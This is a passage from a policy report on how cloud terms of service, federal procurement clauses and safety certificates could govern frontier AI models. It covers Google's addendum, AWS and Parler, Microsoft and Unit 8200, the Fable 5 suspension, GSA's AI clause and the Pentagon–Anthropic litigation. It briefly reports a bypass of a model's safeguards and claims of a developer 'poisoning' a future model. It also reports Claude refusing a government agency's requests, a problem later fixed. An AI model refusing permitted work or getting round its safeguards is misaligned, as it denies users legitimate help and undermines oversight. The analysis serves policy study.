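- Part (d) applies Google's normal data-protection terms and requires automatic deletion once Google has finished the processing. Different terms apply to features that Google hasn't yet made generally available.

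Under Section 2, a reseller that supplies Advanced AI to a customer with no direct agreement with Google must impose equivalent duties on that customer and give Google the right to enforce them directly. Without this section, a user could avoid the safety review by buying the same model from a reseller.

Under Section 3, the addendum lasts as long as the project, though the customer can stop using Advanced AI at any time. Section 4 gives the addendum priority over the rest of the contract where they conflict on Advanced AI.

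Google makes permission to look at customers' data a condition of access. This partly solves the privacy problem that limits what compute providers can see, without breaking Google's promise not to look at that data. For AWS's model catalogue, by contrast, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a fully automated system in which no person reads prompts or answers. Human reviewers can recognise misuse that software misses, but a hospital or law firm may reasonably object to strangers reading its prompts.

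The addendum still leaves a lot to Google's discretion. It doesn't define Advanced AI by any capability or risk, and it doesn't tell Google what to do after finding a violation, so Google has to rely on the suspension rights in its main contract. Those rights have covered generative AI specifically since October 2024, when Google added a section on safety and abuse. The 30-day limit could also make it hard to spot misuse spread over several months.

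Most importantly, the addendum provides for monitoring the people who use a model but places no requirements on the company that trained it. Google could designate a model as Advanced AI and offer it to every customer that accepts the terms, without showing anyone that the model had passed a test.

### Which terms bind a developer

A developer that rents chips to train or run its own model is subject to the provider's general acceptable-use rules. The stricter AI rules mostly don't apply because the developer isn't using the provider's AI services.

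| Term | What it covers | Does it bind a developer that only rents chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable Use Policy, AWS | All AWS services | Yes, but it sets no safety standard for models |
| Acceptable Use Policy, Microsoft | All of Microsoft's online services | Yes, but it sets no safety standard for models |
| Acceptable Use Policy, Google | Google's cloud services, including its AI agent services | Yes, but it sets no safety standard for models |
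| Responsible AI Policy, AWS | AI services that AWS provides, including other companies' models | No |
| AI Code of Conduct, Microsoft | Microsoft's AI services and, since June 2026, all models deployed through Foundry | No |
| Advanced AI Safety Addendum, Google | Features that Google designates as Advanced AI | No |

Under these published terms, a small company that builds a recruitment tool on Microsoft's AI services must test it continuously, but a developer training a frontier model on rented Azure chips has no comparable duty. Providers may have negotiated stricter safety conditions with individual developers, but unpublished conditions are of little use to insurers and government buyers, who can't see them.

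The gap exists because providers can monitor their own AI services far more easily than code running on rented chips, and because they answer to customers for what those services do. But it leaves out the company that knows most about the model and could do most to make it safer.

### A clause for refusing uncertified models

A provider that wanted to refuse uncertified models would need to define which models the rule covers, how developers prove compliance, and what happens when they don't. A workable clause could read:

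1. **Certificate.** The customer must not use the services to offer a frontier model to others unless the model has a current certificate from a recognised body. The provider publishes a list of recognised bodies and the criteria for a frontier model.
2. **Proof.** Before offering the model, the customer gives the provider the certificate, a digital fingerprint of the certified weights, and a list of the accounts that will run them.
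3. **Changes.** The customer notifies the provider within one business day if the certificate lapses, the issuing body suspends it, or the customer changes the model or its safeguards in a way that requires retesting.
4. **Development.** The customer may train and test an uncertified model under agreed security conditions, without giving the public access.
5. **Suspension.** If the certificate is missing or no longer valid, the provider may suspend the accounts serving the model after two business days' notice. It may act at once if the issuing body reports an immediate danger. Unrelated services continue.
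6. **Review.** The customer may take a dispute to an independent reviewer, who must decide within five business days.
7. **Resale.** A customer that resells computing must impose the same duties on its own customers and let the provider enforce them.

Much of this has precedent. The two-day notice matches AWS's procedure for prohibited content, and the resale term follows Google's addendum. AWS already requires customers to supply information it reasonably requests to check their compliance, so it would need to add a new duty to its standard terms but could rely on its existing right to ask questions.

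The exception for development is needed because a model has to run before anyone can test it. It also creates a weakness, because a model can do harm before release, as in the Hugging Face breach. The security conditions in the fourth paragraph would have to cover containment, and the provider would need evidence that the developer was following them.

The second paragraph also has a weakness, because providers would have to rely on the developer's declaration until they can verify which weights are running without reading them. The declaration would still be useful, since a false one would be a clear breach of contract that an employee or investigator could later expose.

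Commercial pressure is a greater obstacle than the drafting. The first provider to adopt such a clause could lose its most valuable customers to a competitor. If the hyperscalers all agreed to adopt the clause, a developer might accuse them of unlawfully colluding to exclude it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell their own AI models, so each could use the clause to turn away a rival. An independent certificate would ease this last problem, because the provider would no longer judge a competitor's model itself, but the first provider to adopt the clause could still lose customers.

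### AWS and Parler

AWS showed how fast a provider can act when it suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after a crowd of Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the company's account at the end of the next day. AWS cited 98 posts that it had reported to Parler over several weeks as encouraging violence, and concluded that Parler couldn't moderate its users effectively. Parler went offline when the deadline passed.

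AWS had first raised the problem in November 2020, so it tolerated the posts for nearly two months before giving Parler little more than a day's notice. It already had the evidence it needed, because anyone with a Parler account could read the posts. It acted only after the violence at the Capitol in January and the public anger that followed, including calls from Amazon employees to drop Parler.

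Parler sued on 11 January in a federal court in Seattle and asked for an injunction to restore its service. It claimed that AWS had broken the contract by not giving it 30 days to fix the problem, and that AWS had conspired with Twitter, a larger AWS customer, to remove a competitor.

Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the injunction on 21 January. She noted that Parler hadn't denied breaching the contract and that a separate clause let AWS suspend or terminate immediately. She found very little evidence that AWS had conspired with Twitter, and rejected the idea that the public interest favoured forcing AWS to host violent posts. Her decision dealt only with temporary relief, and Parler later dropped the federal case and sued in state court.

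The ruling suggests that American courts will be reluctant to make a provider restore service during a dispute, at least when the customer has plainly broken the terms. A developer that challenged a finding about its model's safety would have a stronger argument, because experts could disagree about whether it had broken them. It might also have more time under today's terms. In 2021, AWS could terminate the contract immediately whenever it had grounds to suspend. Now it can do so only if the customer can't fix the problem or has failed to fix it within 30 days. But AWS can still suspend service immediately, which would cause most of the harm to a developer with paying users.

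Parler lost its conspiracy claim because it couldn't show an agreement between AWS and Twitter. If the hyperscalers jointly adopted a certificate clause, a developer could easily prove the agreement, and the dispute would then be over whether it was lawful.

Parler returned on 15 February with a smaller hosting company, about five weeks after going offline. Apple and Google had also removed its app from their stores, which made it harder for Parler to recover its audience. A frontier AI developer would have far fewer alternative suppliers than a social network, which needs only ordinary servers that many companies can provide.

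### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft was slower and more selective when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. On 6 August, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft said its terms forbade using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August it announced a review with help from an outside law firm.

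On 25 September, 50 days after the first press report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the press reports, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Journalists, rather than Microsoft, found the breach. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft didn't read the customer's files in either review. In the later one, it examined its own business records, including accounts and internal messages. Smith acknowledged that the reporters had sources with information Microsoft couldn't access, partly because of its privacy commitments to customers.

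The case shows that a provider can enforce its terms without inspecting a customer's data if someone else supplies a credible lead. For a frontier model, an employee or outside tester could supply that lead by reporting that a developer was running a version the certificate didn't cover. The provider could then check the report against its records of which accounts had used large numbers of chips, when, and for how long.

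Microsoft was also able to suspend particular services and leave the rest of the ministry's contracts in place, including its cybersecurity work. This fits the company's general practice of suspending only as much as necessary, and it made the decision easier. However, removing one unit's storage is simpler than identifying one model among many in a developer's account.

The delay reduced the effect. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to transfer it to AWS. An AI developer could move a model's weights more easily than a vast archive of phone calls, because even a large model takes up only a small fraction of the space. The developer would struggle more to find enough chips to serve that model to millions of people, unless it already had a second provider.

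### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 a frontier model went out of service worldwide after a warning from a compute provider. The sanction came from the US government, not from the provider's terms of service.

Amazon, which hosted Anthropic's models and had invested in the company, told US officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, and Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after adding a new safeguard.

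Amazon had competing interests. As a host and shareholder, it stood to lose money if customers couldn't use Fable 5, which makes its warning harder to dismiss as self-serving. But Amazon also sells its own AI models and could benefit if a rival's model disappeared from the market. Whichever interest was stronger, a government needs someone independent to test a provider's warning before acting on it.

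Export controls are an unusual way to correct a fault in a model's safeguards. They restrict access by other countries and, in some cases, by foreign nationals inside the United States. A developer serving customers over the internet can't easily check every user's nationality, which may help explain why a restriction on exports led to a worldwide withdrawal.

AWS's standard terms would have allowed a narrower response. AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer whose use creates a security risk for third parties, and a serious gap in a model's safeguards could fit that description. But AWS could have acted only on its own servers and in its own catalogue. Anthropic also rented computing from other large cloud providers, where the model could have kept running with the same gap. Anthropic's withdrawal applied wherever the model was running.

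The government's route was not obviously slower either. Access was first restored 19 days after the directive, while AWS's standard agreement gives a customer 30 days to fix a material breach. Businesses using the model had little say in either case, and those that relied on it heavily had to wait or find a substitute.

Airlines can challenge a grounding in a federal court of appeals, but developers have less protection against this kind of government decision. American export-control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for court review of agency decisions, although developers can still bring constitutional claims. A developer that believed the Commerce Department had misjudged a fault might find it quicker to add the safeguard officials wanted than to prove them wrong.

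Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the directive, stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing. The directive relied on separate powers, so the two didn't formally conflict. But developers could have read the order as a sign that the federal government would leave release decisions to them, and no published American standard specified how well a model's safeguards had to resist attack.

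Such a standard would have to tolerate some failures. Outside testers have bypassed the safeguards of many frontier models, and withdrawing every model after any successful bypass would leave few in service. A certificate could specify how much effort and skill a bypass must take, how serious the help it unlocks must be before the developer has to suspend access, and how quickly the developer must fix the weakness. AWS or the Commerce Department could then act on a breach without first deciding what counts as one.

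## How purchasing rules become enforceable obligations

A government can also set safety conditions as a customer, without the export-control powers it used against Fable 5. A developer can turn down the contract, but if it signs and then lies about complying, it runs a much larger risk than it would under a cloud provider's terms of service, because the US government can sue for three times the government's losses.

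### From a White House memo to triple damages

American purchasing policy often starts with an executive order or a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. A memorandum binds agencies, but a supplier has to comply with the requirements only after an agency writes them into a contract that the supplier signs.

Changing the standard federal contract clauses normally involves a period of public comment. An agency that wants to act faster can issue a class deviation, which departs from the regulations for a whole category of contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the civilian government, instructs its purchasing staff to follow deviation text instead of the regulation it replaces (GSA, 2026). Executive Order 14398, issued in March 2026 to stop agencies from dealing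 with contractors that run racially discriminatory diversity programmes, became a contract clause this way. Under a GSA supplement, breaking the clause can lead to suspension or debarment.

Once the clause is in a contract, the supplier usually attests that it complies, and sometimes an auditor checks. A flow-down clause may extend the duty to subcontractors. If the supplier violates the clause, the agency can end the contract for cause. It can also debar the supplier, generally for up to three years, which shuts it out of new contracts across the executive branch. The supplier can appeal a termination to an independent board or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, so it has better protection than a customer that AWS cuts off.

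The heaviest penalty comes from the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against fraud by Civil War suppliers. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not honest mistakes. Employees and other whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered, which gives insiders a strong reason to report fraud that an auditor would miss.

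The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that labelling a requirement a condition of payment doesn't by itself make it material. If officials regularly pay despite knowing about violations, that is strong evidence that the requirement isn't material. An agency that wrote a safety condition into its contracts and then ignored breaches would therefore weaken its case. To prevent this argument, Executive Order 14173, President Trump's 2025 order on diversity programmes, requires contractors to agree in advance that compliance is material. A safety clause could use the same wording, although a court could still consider how officials had behaved.

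### One security review for many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) shows how a purchasing condition can work like a certificate. The Office of Management and Budget created it by memorandum in December 2011, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. It covers cloud services that handle federal information. A provider chooses a security level, and an independent assessor tests the provider's controls, which number more than 300 at the widely used "moderate" level. If officials authorise the service, they list it in a public catalogue, and other agencies can then rely on the same review.

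The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that estimates of the cost of authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Smaller companies find this hard to afford before they have won any federal business. Agencies also haven't always followed the rule. In 2019 the GAO found that 15 of 24 agencies had used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, and one agency had used 90 of them. The agencies wanted the services and weren't penalised for buying them.

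### Certificates for defence suppliers

The Pentagon has required many suppliers to protect sensitive information under a published list of 110 security requirements since the end of 2017. For years it relied mostly on their word. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds checks, and a company that lacks the required status can't win the contract. The Pentagon's estimates of coverage, from its 2024 programme rule, are:

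| Level | Security requirements | Who checks | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The company, every year | 139,201 |
| 2, self-assessed | 110 | The company, every three years | 4,000 |
| 2, certified | 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years | 76,598 |
| 3 | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, every three years | 1,487 |

A senior official at each company must also affirm every year that it still complies. The Pentagon estimated that a Level 2 certificate costs a small company nearly $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Those figures exclude the cost of the security measures, which earlier contracts already required. Main contractors must confirm that subcontractors handling the information have the right status before hiring them.

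CMMC began its general rollout on 10 November 2025, almost six years after its first version came out in January 2020. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessments. The Pentagon scheduled wider use of certification by outside assessors for 10 November 2026 and full coverage for November 2028. An AI safety certificate based on CMMC could take as long to introduce, while frontier models change within months.

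Suppliers that misstate their security to the government can face False Claims Act cases. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, scored its own security at 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant put the true score at −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. The company didn't correct its official score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It had also used an outside email host without making sure the host met security standards equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level. MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million in March 2025, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

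The Justice Department can act on security weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies products with such weaknesses. The department maintained that the company's claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited them. For AI, this suggests that the government could pursue a developer for hiding a failed safety test even if no one had been harmed. However, the sums are small for a large company. Illumina's settlement was about 0.2 per cent of its 2024 revenue.

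### OMB's instructions for buying AI

Two OMB memoranda set the policy for federal AI purchases. M-25-22, issued in April 2025, covers AI in general except national security systems. It directs agencies to favour American AI, avoid dependence on one supplier and stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. If an agency plans a "high-impact" use, such as one that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, the contract must also let the agency do the testing and monitoring that a companion memorandum requires. This requirement depends on how the agency uses the model, so a developer can sell the same model for drafting emails without any such test.

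Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out a July 2025 executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". It requires contracts for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to reflect two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also collect documents such as the developer's acceptable use policy and its model or system card, a report that often describes safety tests. The memorandum doesn't set a minimum result for those tests.

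### GSA's two drafts

GSA turned these policies into a proposed contract clause, 552.239-7001. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use Claude.

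GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June, after contractors objected. The comparison below uses the March text and three law firms' accounts of the revision: Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

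| Provision | March draft | June draft | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that contractors provide or use under GSA's long-term Schedule contracts | LLMs that process government data under any GSA contract, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Data |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and work described in the contract | Freedom of use |
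| Refusals | The system must not refuse requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies | Removed | Safety, which the ban could have weakened |
| Weaker guardrails | Supplier gives notice within seven days of identifying the change | Kept, with faster notice of some unplanned changes | Safety |
| Government testing | At any time, with tests the government can keep secret | Kept, but officials must explain a penalty for bias | Safety and neutrality |
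| Human oversight | Officials can intervene and trace the system's steps | Kept | Safety |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours, then daily | Kept | Data security |
| Government data | Government owns it; no training on it | Kept, with new protection for the contractor's own material | Data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to meet the unbiased AI principles | Contractor must "ensure" it meets them | Neutrality |
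| Origin | American AI only, including components | Maximise American-controlled LLMs; foreign components allowed if they pose no control risk | American origin |
| Other suppliers | Main contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate flow-down clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Enforcement |
| Cost of ending the contract over bias | Contractor pays, without a cap | Contractor pays up to a cap, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Enforcement |
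| Trade secrets | Confidential handling | No duty to hand over source code, model weights or trade secrets | Enforcement |

The licence and the ban on refusals would have pushed suppliers towards fewer safety restrictions. But the March draft said suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a developer could probably have kept refusals the model had learned in training, but not a separate filter or a contract term that enforced its own usage policy. This would have been an odd result for safety, since a filter is much easier to adjust than a trained model.

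Both drafts required contractors to disclose changes they made to comply with rules other than US federal ones. A developer that added safeguards to satisfy the EU AI Act could have kept them but would have had to tell its American customer.

### The clause GSA adopted

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation on 28 September 2026, and it came into force on 19 October (MeriTalk, *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). The clause applies to new solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, but until then it can withdraw the clause as quickly as it introduced it (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reported that GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts on 6 November. Ramsden and Loring (2026) had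 expected contractors to get 60 days to accept it.

The final version covers fewer purchases than the June draft. It applies only when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a chatbot only in its own back office is exempt. The neutrality provisions shrank most. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes how GSA replaced the June draft's principles with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The final version keeps the preference for American-controlled systems but makes an exception for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights.

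The safety provisions also remained largely intact. A supplier must report within seven days any material change that weakens guardrails, and the government can run automated safety tests. It can also suspend use of the LLM "at any time", whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. The supplier must offer "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, including a summary of the steps the system records, but it need not explain the model's internal reasoning.

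An agency could use these powers against a model it considered dangerous. But the clause doesn't require a developer to show that a model has passed any safety test before selling it to the government. The seven-day notice can also arrive after officials have begun using the weakened version.

GSA's AI contracting clause requires contractors to make their best efforts to vet subcontractors that handle government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors can rely on attestations and existing audit or certification material. Without much redrafting, GSA could add a frontier-model safety certificate to that material and require it for the most capable models. A false statement about the certificate could then create liability under the False Claims Act.

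### Purchasing rules that ask for safety evidence

Some other public buyers already ask for evidence before they sign a contract. California's 2024 guidelines for state purchases of generative AI require bidders to disclose the AI and complete a factsheet about the model. The purchasing department's chief information officer must review this evidence and assess the risks before the state buys. The evidence comes largely from the seller, so the rule works more like disclosure than certification.

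The European Commission has published model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, that public bodies can attach to AI purchases. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to run a risk-management process, document the system, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. The buyer can have the supplier audited. The clauses are optional and cover particular uses of AI, such as assessing benefit claims. They do not address whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

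### How much a federal contract is worth to a developer

The US government's direct spending gives it little financial hold over the largest developers. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $47 billion in May 2026. The contract's share was:

- $200 million ÷ $47 billion = 0.43 per cent, if the Pentagon spent the whole amount in one year
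- $100 million ÷ $47 billion = 0.21 per cent, if it spread the spending evenly over two years

Even the higher figure is about a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue. Its share of revenue had fallen fast. In August 2025, soon after the award, Anthropic reported annualised revenue of more than $5 billion, so $100 million a year would have been up to 2 per cent.

These sums leave out civilian agencies and purchases through other companies, but civilian sales started from almost nothing. GSA's August 2025 agreement gave all three branches of government access to Claude for $1, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). In October 2026 GSA announced a successor that charges by usage at a 40 per cent discount. Anthropic presumably accepted $1 because it expected later sales or valued the government as a reference customer, so losing federal business would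 harm it more than the loss of current revenue alone.

### What could make the lever larger

Flow-down clauses can reach a developer through companies that depend on federal work far more than the developer does. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, for example, gets about 98 per cent of its revenue from the US government. Debarment would threaten its survival, so it would have reason to drop a model that put its contracts at risk. If the government required every contractor to use only certified frontier models on federal work, the condition would apply across roughly $755 billion of annual contract spending. Most of that spending is unrelated to AI, but the suppliers that receive it also buy AI.

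The June draft extended duties to developers and operators that might have no contract with the government, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Contractors objected that they could not impose terms on such companies. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called these flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A contractor can download such a model without negotiating with the developer, which may not know about the federal contract.

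GSA's final clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for that approach in a comment Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The approach makes sense for protecting data, because a developer that never sees government files can't leak them. It works much less well for safety because, like the cloud providers' AI rules, it can leave out the company that trained the model.

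In cybersecurity, passing contract duties down the supply chain (flow-down) extended the legal risk, but it took outside checks to find out whether companies were complying. MORSECORP had to answer for its choice of email host, which shows that the government can hold a contractor responsible for another company's shortcomings. The Pentagon introduced CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program, because many suppliers still lacked the security they had been promising in contracts for years.

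Private buyers might also copy the government's conditions. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that required green certification for new municipal buildings. In a 2014 paper, they found that private developers in those cities certified more buildings than developers in similar cities without the rule, and that more local professionals trained in the standard. Other organizations have imitated FedRAMP too, including GovRAMP, a nonprofit that adapted FedRAMP's approach for state and local governments.

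Private buyers don't always adopt the standards that a government requires in its own purchasing. In 1990 the US government began requiring agencies to buy networking products that followed a set of international standards known as OSI. Private buyers and many agencies preferred the internet's own protocols, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

The green-building example is the more encouraging precedent for AI safety, but it depended on an existing certificate that any developer could apply for. A bank that copied GSA's clause today would get useful terms on data and notice of weaker guardrails, but it would have no equivalent certificate to ask for. A developer can also build a separate version of its model for government customers, and safeguards added there may not reach the version everyone else uses.

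## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic over usage restrictions

Anthropic makes a version of Claude for national-security customers, called Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than its commercial models. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company give up the last two restrictions it was insisting on. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

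### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout that time, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

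In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new internal AI platform. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and lethal operations. It argued that surveillance law predated what AI had made possible, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal operations reliably. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI.

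Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who should have the final say over permitted uses.

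Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

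### What the orders prohibited

President Trump and Hegseth announced their orders on social media on 27 February. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes.

| Order | Legal basis | What it prohibited | Position after both court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | None cited | Any use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies, with up to six months to phase it out | A court blocked most of the agencies involved from carrying it out |
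| Hegseth's post, 27 February | None cited | Any commercial dealings with Anthropic by companies that do business with the military | Set aside |
| Designation, 3 March | Section 3252 of title 10, enacted in 2011 after Congress took up the issue in 2010 | Anthropic products in purchases for national security systems, whether Anthropic was the contractor or a subcontractor | Set aside |
| Designation, 3 March | Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) | Anthropic products in the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for it | In force |

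Hegseth's post went furthest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the military, and the post, taken literally, would have made them choose between keeping that business and renting computing to Anthropic. A Pentagon purchasing decision could then have cut Anthropic off from their computing. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this part of the order.

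The surviving designation is narrower but hard to apply. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. A standard contract clause applies the ban to individual companies by forbidding them to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review points out that this leaves contractors unsure whether they can use, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports military work. Some may stop using Claude company-wide to be safe.

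### Why the California court set aside one designation

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On 26 March she suspended the orders challenged in that case, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this language is aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

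The evidence of a technical threat was also weak. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new model before use. The government dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

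Lin also found procedural failures. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who held a different post. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Anthropic also had no chance to respond before the orders took effect, and Lin held that this violated its right to due process.

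For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless. It argued that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin disagreed, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply-chain concern. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public, and his post attacked the company's "arrogance". Michael's memo also cited Anthropic's hostility in the press. On 4 March, two days after writing that memo, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

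Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still stop buying Claude, choose another supplier, and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court voted two to one to uphold the designation.

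Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Its central question was what "manipulate" means. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words limited "manipulate" to hostile acts. The majority gave the word a neutral meaning: to skilfully arrange, operate or control. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as looking to "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

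The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation simply by training it not to perform certain tasks. It cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. One incident in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that the policy covering the Pentagon's use was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority was therefore concerned with what a later version might refuse to do, even if the current one complied.

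Anthropic's other arguments also failed. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over reviewing Claude's uses system by system. It held that, given the urgency, a chance to respond after the exclusion was enough. It also found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. It reasoned that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, and that the Pentagon had kept seeking Anthropic's business after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

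Both courts can be right about their statutes, because the wording differs, and the majority acknowledged that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. The courts' findings on speech are much harder to reconcile. The government told Lin that its continued negotiations with Anthropic showed it wasn't punishing the company for speaking out, but she took them as evidence that officials didn't really consider Anthropic dangerous.

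Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate", reading FASCSA as covering deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. MeriTalk quotes her warning that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Full courts rarely grant such requests, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's findings improve Anthropic's chances. In California, the government appealed Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's permanent injunction remains in place.

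### The case for the Pentagon

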